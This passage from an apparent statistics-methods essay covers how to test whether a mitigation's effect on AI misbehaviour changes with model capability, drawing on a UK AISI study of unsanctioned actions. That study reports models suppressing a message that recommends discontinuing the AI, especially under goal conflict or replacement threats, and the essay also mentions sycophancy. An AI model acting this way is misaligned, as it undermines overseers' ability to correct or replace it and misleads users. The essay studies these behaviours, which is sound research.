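Percentage points are the better scale when the consequences depend on the number of cases. If a prompt halves the odds of sycophancy, it prevents about 167,000 sycophantic answers per million conversations in a model with a baseline rate of 50%, and about 47,000 in a model with a baseline rate of 10%. A developer deciding where to use the prompt first should compare these numbers, even if the prompt works by the same mechanism in both models.

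Odds are usually better for comparing mechanisms. Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that a rise from 1% to 5% is much more significant than one from 50% to 54%, although both are 4 percentage points. Changes from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds, so they count as about equal, which Järviniemi and colleagues consider desirable. This seems reasonable for a study of what drives rare behaviour, where differences in percentage points would mostly show which models misbehave often.

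But odds ratios are hard to estimate when behaviour is very rare. If a model misbehaves in 1 of 200 conversations without a treatment and 2 of 200 with it, the odds ratio is 2, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 22. Estimating a doubling of the odds from a 1% baseline takes about 18 times as many conversations as estimating one from a 50% baseline with the same precision, or 3,600 per condition instead of 200. If there are no cases in either condition, the odds ratio can't be calculated. Järviniemi and colleagues often saw no cases for a given model and test environment. They sampled some combinations more heavily than others and pooled the data in a Bayesian regression, but the data for six of their 23 models were still inconclusive in one of the main analyses.

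Using odds to compare mechanisms also assumes that an underlying tendency produces the observed rate through one particular S-shaped curve, and that equal changes in the tendency are equally important. Researchers rarely defend these assumptions. Rohrer and Arslan note that psychologists tend to interpret the odds-based coefficients by default, while an editorial in the *American Sociological Review* told sociologists not to use them for claims about interactions. Rohrer and Arslan advise choosing the scale to fit the question, and reporting results on several scales when more than one is defensible.

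For a ladder, this means choosing the main scale before collecting data and publishing the rate in each condition for every model, so that readers can calculate the result on the other scale. If the two scales disagree, the conclusion should name the scale, as in "the prompt prevents fewer cases in stronger models, but its odds ratio is about the same." Bogdan's preregistered test used both scales, requiring the interaction to be negative in log odds and the implied drop in accuracy to exceed 6 points.

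### Keeping rates away from the ends

The choice of scale matters much less when all rates are near the middle. In the invented example with twelve models, every rate lies between 22% and 66%, and the slope is 1.7 standard errors from zero in percentage points (p = 0.12) and 1.8 in log odds (p = 0.11). A pilot study can help find prompts for which most models' rates lie between roughly 20% and 80%, both with and without the treatment.

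Choosing prompts this way can create a false effect. Suppose a researcher runs many candidate prompts ten times each without the treatment and keeps those that produce sycophancy at least five times. If every candidate has a true rate of 30%, the selected prompts will average 54% in the pilot and 30% when run again. Using the pilot as the control condition would make a treatment with no effect appear to reduce sycophancy by 24 points. To avoid this, the researcher should discard the pilot data and collect new data for both conditions.

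Collecting new data doesn't remove the bias that comes from tuning prompts under only one condition. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a researcher who keeps adjusting a scenario in which a model faces replacement until it misbehaves, then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably become rarer even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher chose adjustments that produced misbehaviour when the threat was present. The researcher may then wrongly conclude that the threat caused it. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing each adjustment on randomly chosen versions of the scenario and randomly chosen models. In a comparison of models with different capabilities, tuning the prompts on a single model could similarly make that model look unusual.

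The selection also makes the prompts less representative. Järviniemi and colleagues had to modify their environments to see any unsanctioned behaviour, and they caution that models may act differently in such settings, for instance by role-playing more. A slope measured on prompts with a 50% baseline may be a good guide to how a mitigation's effect changes with capability, but it is little help in estimating how many cases the mitigation would prevent in ordinary use, where the baseline may be 1%.

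## Reporting a trend instead of a test

Testing whether an effect depends on capability takes dozens of unrelated models, which few researchers can get (see "How many models the test needs"). They can still report a descriptive trend, meaning the slope and its uncertainty for the models they tested, without claiming that it holds for models in general. Järviniemi and colleagues came close to this in their April 2026 study, which used a very large number of samples and measured average effects well but left the effect of capability unclear.

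### 628,653 samples from 23 models

Järviniemi and colleagues studied what leads language models to take unsanctioned actions, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. They built 11 test environments from six basic scenarios and varied up to 12 factors in each, randomly and independently. Six factors are strategic, meaning they should matter to an AI that pursues its own goals. Examples are a conflict between its goals and those of the humans, and a threat to replace it. The other six include the date, the instructions on how independently to act, and the amount of irrelevant filler content.

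The preregistration listed three questions: how much of the models' behaviour the strategic factors explain, whether they explain more of it in more capable models, and whether any single factor's effect changes with capability.

The answer to the first question was fairly firm. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what all 12 factors explained, and for most models the share was between 30% and 70%. Giving the AI a goal and setting its goal against the humans' goals had two of the largest effects. In 92% of the cases where either had a clear effect on one model in one environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, reports that each changed the rate by a factor of roughly 1.5.

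To answer the two questions about capability, Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the models into four groups of five or six, mainly by METR's time horizons. They found no clear trend in the role of the strategic factors. Goal conflict seemed to have a larger effect on more capable models, though the effect varied a lot between models. Filler content also seemed to show a trend, but its effect depended on the developer. It increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, made almost no difference in Google's and had mixed effects in OpenAI's.

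As a check, they plotted the share explained by strategic factors against each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and again saw no strong trend. This check doesn't cover the trend for goal conflict.

### Why the samples settle one question and not the other

The study has about 27,000 samples per model. Unsanctioned behaviour occurred in 21% of them, and 75% included a goal conflict. If the cases were spread evenly over the environments, the sampling error of the effect of goal conflict on one model would be only about 0.03 in log odds. (The real errors are larger, because many models never misbehaved in some environments.)

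Suppose the true effects vary between models of equal capability with a standard deviation of 0.4 in log odds. The average over 23 models then has a standard error of 0.08. An odds ratio of 1.5, or 0.41 in log odds, is almost five standard errors from zero.

With the same figures and evenly spaced models, the odds ratio would have to rise by a factor of about 2.25 from the weakest model to the strongest, for example from 1.5 to 3.4, for the study to have 80% power to detect the change. Ten times as many samples would reduce the standard error of the slope by less than 1%. The 23 models also come from only four developers, so the effective number of models may be lower (see "Why related models count for less than their number").

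The grouping makes the trends even harder to interpret. All three Llama models are in the weakest group, all three Gemini models are in the next one, and seven of the eight Claude models are in the top two. If filler content affects Claude and Llama models in opposite directions, its effect will seem to rise with capability even if it doesn't depend on capability. Järviniemi and colleagues avoided this mistake by plotting the effect for every model.

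A perfect trend across four groups is also fairly common by chance. A factor with no real trend has a 1 in 12 chance of showing one. If none of the 12 factors had an effect that depended on capability, at least one would still show a perfect trend about 65% of the time, assuming the factors' errors are independent.

The trend for goal conflict depends heavily on a few models and one environment. The effect was especially large in the three Claude 4.5 models, above all in an environment where the user asks the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Without a goal conflict, these models almost always sent the email. When they didn't send it, they often asked the user for clarification first. When Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis without this environment and three others in which the "unsanctioned" action might be well-intentioned, the effect of goal conflict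 became much smaller in the top two groups.

Leaving out these environments also reduced the share explained by strategic factors in the top two groups but hardly changed it in the bottom two. So the apparent lack of a trend in that share depends partly on which environments are included.

In the regression for each group, a factor has the same effect on every model and in every environment, so the intervals leave out most of the variation between models and between environments. In a footnote, Järviniemi and colleagues describe a better approach, in which each model has its own sensitivity to a factor and a large sample from one environment counts as a single data point. They didn't use it because it would have needed many more environments than they could build.

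They write that their findings on differences between models "should not be viewed as conclusive". This seems right, but the study is still useful because they published the effects on individual models and all the transcripts, so other researchers can add new models to these data.

### What to report

The next table shows a descriptive report for the invented example from "What it means for an effect to depend on model capability", in which a prompt reduces sycophancy by 20 points on average across twelve models. For the within-family slopes, models A, C, E, G and I are assumed to come from one developer and the other seven from a second.

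| What to report | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect on each model, with its interval | Model A: 31 points (24 to 38), and so on for all twelve |
| Slope per 10 points of capability | −2.3 points (−5.2 to +0.7) |
| Change from the weakest model to the strongest | −12 points (−29 to +4) |
| Slope with each model left out in turn | −1.7 to −3.0 points |
| Slopes within the two families | −1.2 and −0.6 points |
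| Smallest change the study had 80% power to detect | 23 points |

Readers need the effect on every model because an average can hide opposite effects. Lee and colleagues also tested their 14 models on short, direct requests for dangerous information. Switching from English to Korean lowered the compliance rate by an average of only 0.9 percentage points. But the rate fell by 4.5 points in the five closed models and rose by 6.0 points in the five open ones (the other four were Korean regional models).

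The interval for the slope should use the t distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom. A common alternative is to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, as if the researcher knew τ instead of estimating it from a few models. With five models, a test based on 1.96 standard errors gives a false positive about 14% of the time.

*A Comparison of Procedures to Test for Moderators in Mixed-Effects Meta-Regression Models* (Viechtbauer, López-López and colleagues, 2015) compared six ways of testing a slope in simulated meta-analyses of 5 to 80 studies. The usual test, which uses a threshold of 1.96, gave too many false positives in most conditions, especially when there were few studies and they varied a lot. Only a permutation test and a t test proposed by Knapp and Hartung kept the false positive rate near 5% throughout.

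The choice of test can matter even with many studies. Viechtbauer and colleagues reanalysed 46 studies of writing exercises in schools to see whether longer programmes work better. The usual test gave p = 0.04, but the other two gave non-significant results.

The t interval also has limits. *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification for random-effects meta-analysis with few studies* (2015) reports that the related interval for an average is reliable only if the studies have similar standard errors. On a ladder, giving each model the same number of prompts usually makes the standard errors similar when the effect is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured in log odds and some models are near a floor or ceiling. A modified version of the interval reduces the problem but is very conservative when there are few studies.

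When the slope is reported as the change in the effect from the weakest to the strongest model, it has the same units as the average effect, so the two are easy to compare.

Leaving out one model at a time shows whether the slope depends on a single model. Here the slope stays negative whichever model is left out, and it is never significant. Järviniemi and colleagues' results are a reason to leave out one test environment at a time as well.

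In the example, the slopes within each model family are much flatter than the overall slope. The prompt reduces sycophancy by an average of 29 points in the first developer's models, which are weaker on average, and by 14 points in the second's. Most of the overall slope therefore comes from the difference between the developers. When each developer has its own intercept, the common slope is −0.8 points per 10 points of capability, with an interval from −2.5 to +0.8.

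The smallest detectable change shows what the study could have missed. The researcher calculates it from the slope's standard error, so it doesn't depend on the observed slope. In the example, the study could have detected a change with 80% power only if the change was larger than the average effect.

The researcher should also report which analyses were planned in advance and which models are missing. Järviniemi and colleagues list their departures from the preregistration. They left out three planned "pro" versions of OpenAI models because of cost, so the study probably lacks some of the most capable models.

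### How to word it

These sentences give model wording for three possible results. The first two use invented numbers, and the third uses the twelve-model example.

- A rising trend: "Among the 24 models we tested, the prompt's effect grew by 3 points for every 10 points of capability (95% interval 1 to 5). More capable models were also newer, so we can't say whether capability caused the increase."
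- A flat trend: "Among the 60 models we tested, the prompt's effect changed by 0.2 points for every 10 points of capability (95% interval −0.8 to +1.2). Before the study, we had decided that changes below 1.5 points would not matter in practice."
- An unclear trend: "Among the 12 models we tested, the prompt's effect fell by 2.3 points for every 10 points of capability, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 5.2 to a rise of 0.7. The effect may shrink greatly with capability or not at all."

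The flat trend and the unclear trend are both non-significant, so "we found no significant trend" could describe either. Only the width of the confidence interval distinguishes them. A researcher can call a trend flat if the interval excludes every change large enough to matter. A large p-value isn't enough, because a study with very few models will usually get one regardless of the true slope.

By this standard, the trend in the role of strategic factors is unclear rather than flat. Järviniemi and colleagues had usable estimates of the share for 17 of their 23 models. If those estimates have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, which would fit a typical range of 30% to 70%, and the models are evenly spaced in capability, the interval for the change from the weakest model to the strongest extends about 25 points to either side. Järviniemi and colleagues could then miss a rise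 in the share from 40% in the weakest model to 65% in the strongest. The heading in UK AISI's summary, "No clear trend with capability overall", is therefore more accurate than "no trend" would be.

Writers should say when an effect appears in only some models. Lee and colleagues write in their abstract that a Korean setting weakens the effect of the Korean language "in a subset of models". They add that the pattern doesn't follow the models' country of origin or openness. The weakening is clearest in K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, which are both Korean, but it is absent in half of the Korean-tuned models.

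### Exact tests

A permutation test doesn't assume that effects are normally distributed. If the effect is unrelated to capability, every way of pairing the K effects with the K capability scores is equally likely. The researcher calculates the slope's test statistic for each pairing and finds the share of these statistics that are at least as extreme as the observed one. An exact rank test does the same with ranks.

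metafor's *Permutation Tests for 'rma.uni' Objects*, the documentation for a widely used meta-analysis package, gives the smallest possible two-sided p-values. They are 0.083 with four models and 0.017 with five. Unlike a rank test, a test on the actual values can be significant with five models even if two models with close values are out of order. Twelve models have about 479 million pairings, so the software uses a random sample of them.

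When models share a capability score, there are fewer distinct pairings. With three models at each end of the capability range there are only 20, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10. With four at each end there are 70, and it can reach 0.029. The most efficient design for estimating a slope, which puts half the models at each end, therefore needs at least eight models for an exact test to reach significance.

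The test assumes that the effects are interchangeable when capability has no influence, which is false for related models. One remedy is to swap capability scores only within families. With six pairs of related models, this gives 2⁶ = 64 arrangements and a smallest possible p-value of 0.031. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.063. *Permutation inference methods for multivariate meta-analysis* (2018) discusses tests that likewise have 2ⁿ arrangements for n studies. It concludes that they remain exact in extremely small samples but may be conservative, meaning that they miss real effects more often than necessary.

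Viechtbauer and colleagues prefer the permutation test to the t test when the studies aren't a random sample from a larger population. The models in most ladders aren't a random sample either, since researchers usually choose them by price, availability and fame. The permutation test's result then applies only to the models tested, as a descriptive trend does. But Viechtbauer and colleagues found in simulations that the two tests had almost the same power, so using a permutation test doesn't make up for having few models.

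### Partial pooling and priors

Partial pooling estimates each model's effect partly from its own data and partly from the other models. It moves the estimate from the measured effect towards the fitted line, and further when the sampling error is large compared with τ. In the invented example, the prompt reduces sycophancy by a measured 33 points in model E, while the line predicts 22. With a τ of 7 and a sampling error of 3.4, the pooled estimate is about 31. Partial pooling usually improves the estimates for individual models, but it adds almost no information about the slope.

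A Bayesian analysis can add information in the form of a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the researcher thinks about the slope before seeing the data. Suppose the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of ω. If the slope's standard error is SE, then:

pooled slope = observed slope × ω²/(ω² + SE²)

The table applies this to the twelve invented models and to the five real models on which Starace compared scaffolds. Slopes are in points per 10 points of capability. The calculation treats the standard errors as known, which makes the intervals that use a prior somewhat too narrow.

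| Standard deviation of the prior | Twelve invented models | Starace's five models |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | −2.3 (−5.2 to +0.7) | −7 (−39 to +25) |
| 5 | −2.1 (−4.6 to +0.4) | −1.4 (−10.2 to +7.4) |
| 2 | −1.6 (−3.7 to +0.6) | −0.3 (−4.1 to +3.6) |
| 1 | −0.8 (−2.4 to +0.7) | −0.1 (−2.0 to +1.9) |

With five models, the interval depends almost entirely on the prior. A prior with a standard deviation of 2 has a 95% interval from −3.9 to +3.9 before any data, and Starace's five models barely change it. A reader who saw only the resulting interval might think the study had ruled out a steep slope.

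Priors can be very useful for τ, which is hard to estimate well from only a few models. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (2016) compared intervals for the average effect in simulated meta-analyses. Intervals based on the normal distribution were often too narrow, and those based on Knapp and Hartung's method became extremely wide when there were very few studies. Bayesian intervals with a suitable prior did well and were usually narrower, but with very few studies they depended on the choice of prior.

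A researcher who uses a prior should take it from earlier studies of similar treatments, state it before collecting data, and also report the results without it and with at least one alternative prior. If these results differ greatly, the data contain little information about the slope.

### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test can show that a trend is flat enough not to matter. The researcher chooses a lower and an upper margin, the steepest downward and upward slopes that would be unimportant in practice. Two one-sided tests at the 5% level check whether the slope is above the lower margin and below the upper one. Both are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the slope lies between the margins.

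For the twelve invented models, the 90% interval runs from −4.6 to +0.1 points per 10 points of capability. It extends below −2, so the test can't show equivalence with a margin of 2 points. Even if the estimated slope had been zero, the same scatter would have required a margin of 2.4 points. That margin allows the effect to change by 13 points from the least to the most capable model, which is too much to call flat when the average effect is 20 points.

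An equivalence test, which checks whether a slope is close to zero, needs slightly more models than an ordinary test needs to detect a slope as large as the margin. If the true slope is zero, each margin must be 2.9 standard errors away for the equivalence test to have 80% power. An ordinary test has the same power when the true slope is 2.8 standard errors from zero. In the design from "How many models the test needs", ruling out a 10-point change takes about 75 evenly spaced models, while detecting one takes 69. An equivalence test on a small ladder will therefore almost always fail, and it is mainly useful for making the researcher state which changes would matter.

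The test is also easy to misuse, because a researcher who has already seen the interval can always choose a margin wide enough to contain it. And the test can't detect an effect that rises and then falls.

### Predicting the next model

A researcher can also publish a prediction for a model that doesn't exist yet, then test it when the model comes out. The difference between the new model's measured effect and the prediction has three independent sources of error. The new model varies around the line like any other, the height of the line is uncertain, and so is its slope. If c is the new model's capability and c̄ is the mean capability on the ladder, then:

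variance of the prediction error = v² + v²/K + (c − c̄)² × v²/(K·S²)

95% prediction interval = predicted effect ± t × v × √(1 + 1/K + (c − c̄)²/(K·S²))

Here v is the standard deviation of the measured effects around the line, and t is the threshold for K − 2 degrees of freedom, which is 2.2 with twelve models. The formula assumes that the researcher uses as many prompts to test the new model as for each old one. Since nobody knows the capability score of an unreleased model, the researcher should publish the whole formula, along with the prompts and the scoring method. Anyone can then insert the score once it is available.

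| Capability of the new model | Predicted effect (points) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 127.5 (middle of the ladder) | 20 | 2 to 38 |
| 160 | 13 | −8 to 33 |
| 180 | 8 | −16 to 32 |

These intervals are wide mainly because models of equal capability differ in the size of their effect. Even if the researcher knew the true line exactly, this scatter would make the interval extend 15 points to either side. A researcher who assumed no trend would predict an effect between about 0 and 40 points for a model with a score of 160, which is almost the same as the prediction from the sloping line. One new model is therefore very unlikely to show whether there is a trend.

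Predictions for a particular family can be more precise. If the twelve models come from two developers, as in the reporting example, and each developer has its own intercept, the interval for a model with a score of 160 is 13 to 37 points for the first developer and 1 to 22 for the second. An effect of 5 points in the first developer's next model would be clearly surprising, even though the wider interval of −8 to 33 includes it.

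Several new models make a better test than one. If the method works, about one in 20 should fall outside its interval. If the researcher updates the line after each release, the misses are independent, and three or more misses in ten models would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. That many misses would suggest that the line bends, that the models vary more than the researcher estimated, or that developers have changed something important. Ten new models with scores near 160 would also reduce the standard error of the slope in the example from 1.3 to 0.8 points.

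Published predictions are harder to tailor to the data than an ordinary regression, because the researcher commits to them in advance. But even an accurate prediction doesn't show that capability causes the trend, since safety training and other factors may change along with capability.

### Combining small studies

Researchers can combine small studies into a proper test if each study publishes its effect on each model, with the standard error and the model's capability score. Five studies like the invented one, each with twelve different and unrelated models, would together estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.6 points instead of 1.3. A true slope of −2 would then be more than three standard errors from zero.

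The gain comes from testing different models. If all five studies use the same twelve models, combining the studies reduces only the sampling error, and the standard error falls from 1.3 to 1.2. A new study of a well-known treatment should therefore include models that earlier studies left out, plus one or two that all the studies share, to check that the measurements agree.

The studies also need the same treatment, outcome and capability index, or at least similar ones. A separate intercept for each study allows for differences in the average effect. If the slope also varies between studies, perhaps because each words the prompt differently, the number of studies limits the precision as well.

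Combining published results works only if researchers also publish their flat and unclear trends. Otherwise the combined slope will be exaggerated too.

### Do readers treat a trend as a finding?

One objection to descriptive reports is that readers will ignore the qualifications. Researchers sometimes ignore them too, as Jittham did in the abstract of the six-model study. UK AISI mentions "substantial variation between models" in its summary's text on goal conflict, but writes only "Our results show an increased sensitivity to goal conflict for more capable models" in a figure caption. A reader who copies the figure into a presentation will probably copy the caption too.

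A significance test doesn't solve this problem. Many readers will take a non-significant result to mean that the effect doesn't depend on capability. If a small study finds a significant slope, it will usually have exaggerated it, and the p-value doesn't show this. Giving an interval in the same sentence as the slope at least limits what a careful reader can conclude. With an interval "from a fall of 5.2 to a rise of 0.7", it is hard to claim that the study has shown the effect to be stable.

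The objection still has some force, because people quoting a result can easily leave out the interval. When the interval includes changes that would lead to opposite decisions, researchers should probably report only the average effect in the title and abstract. The slope can go next to the plot of individual models, where readers can see how far the models scatter around the line.
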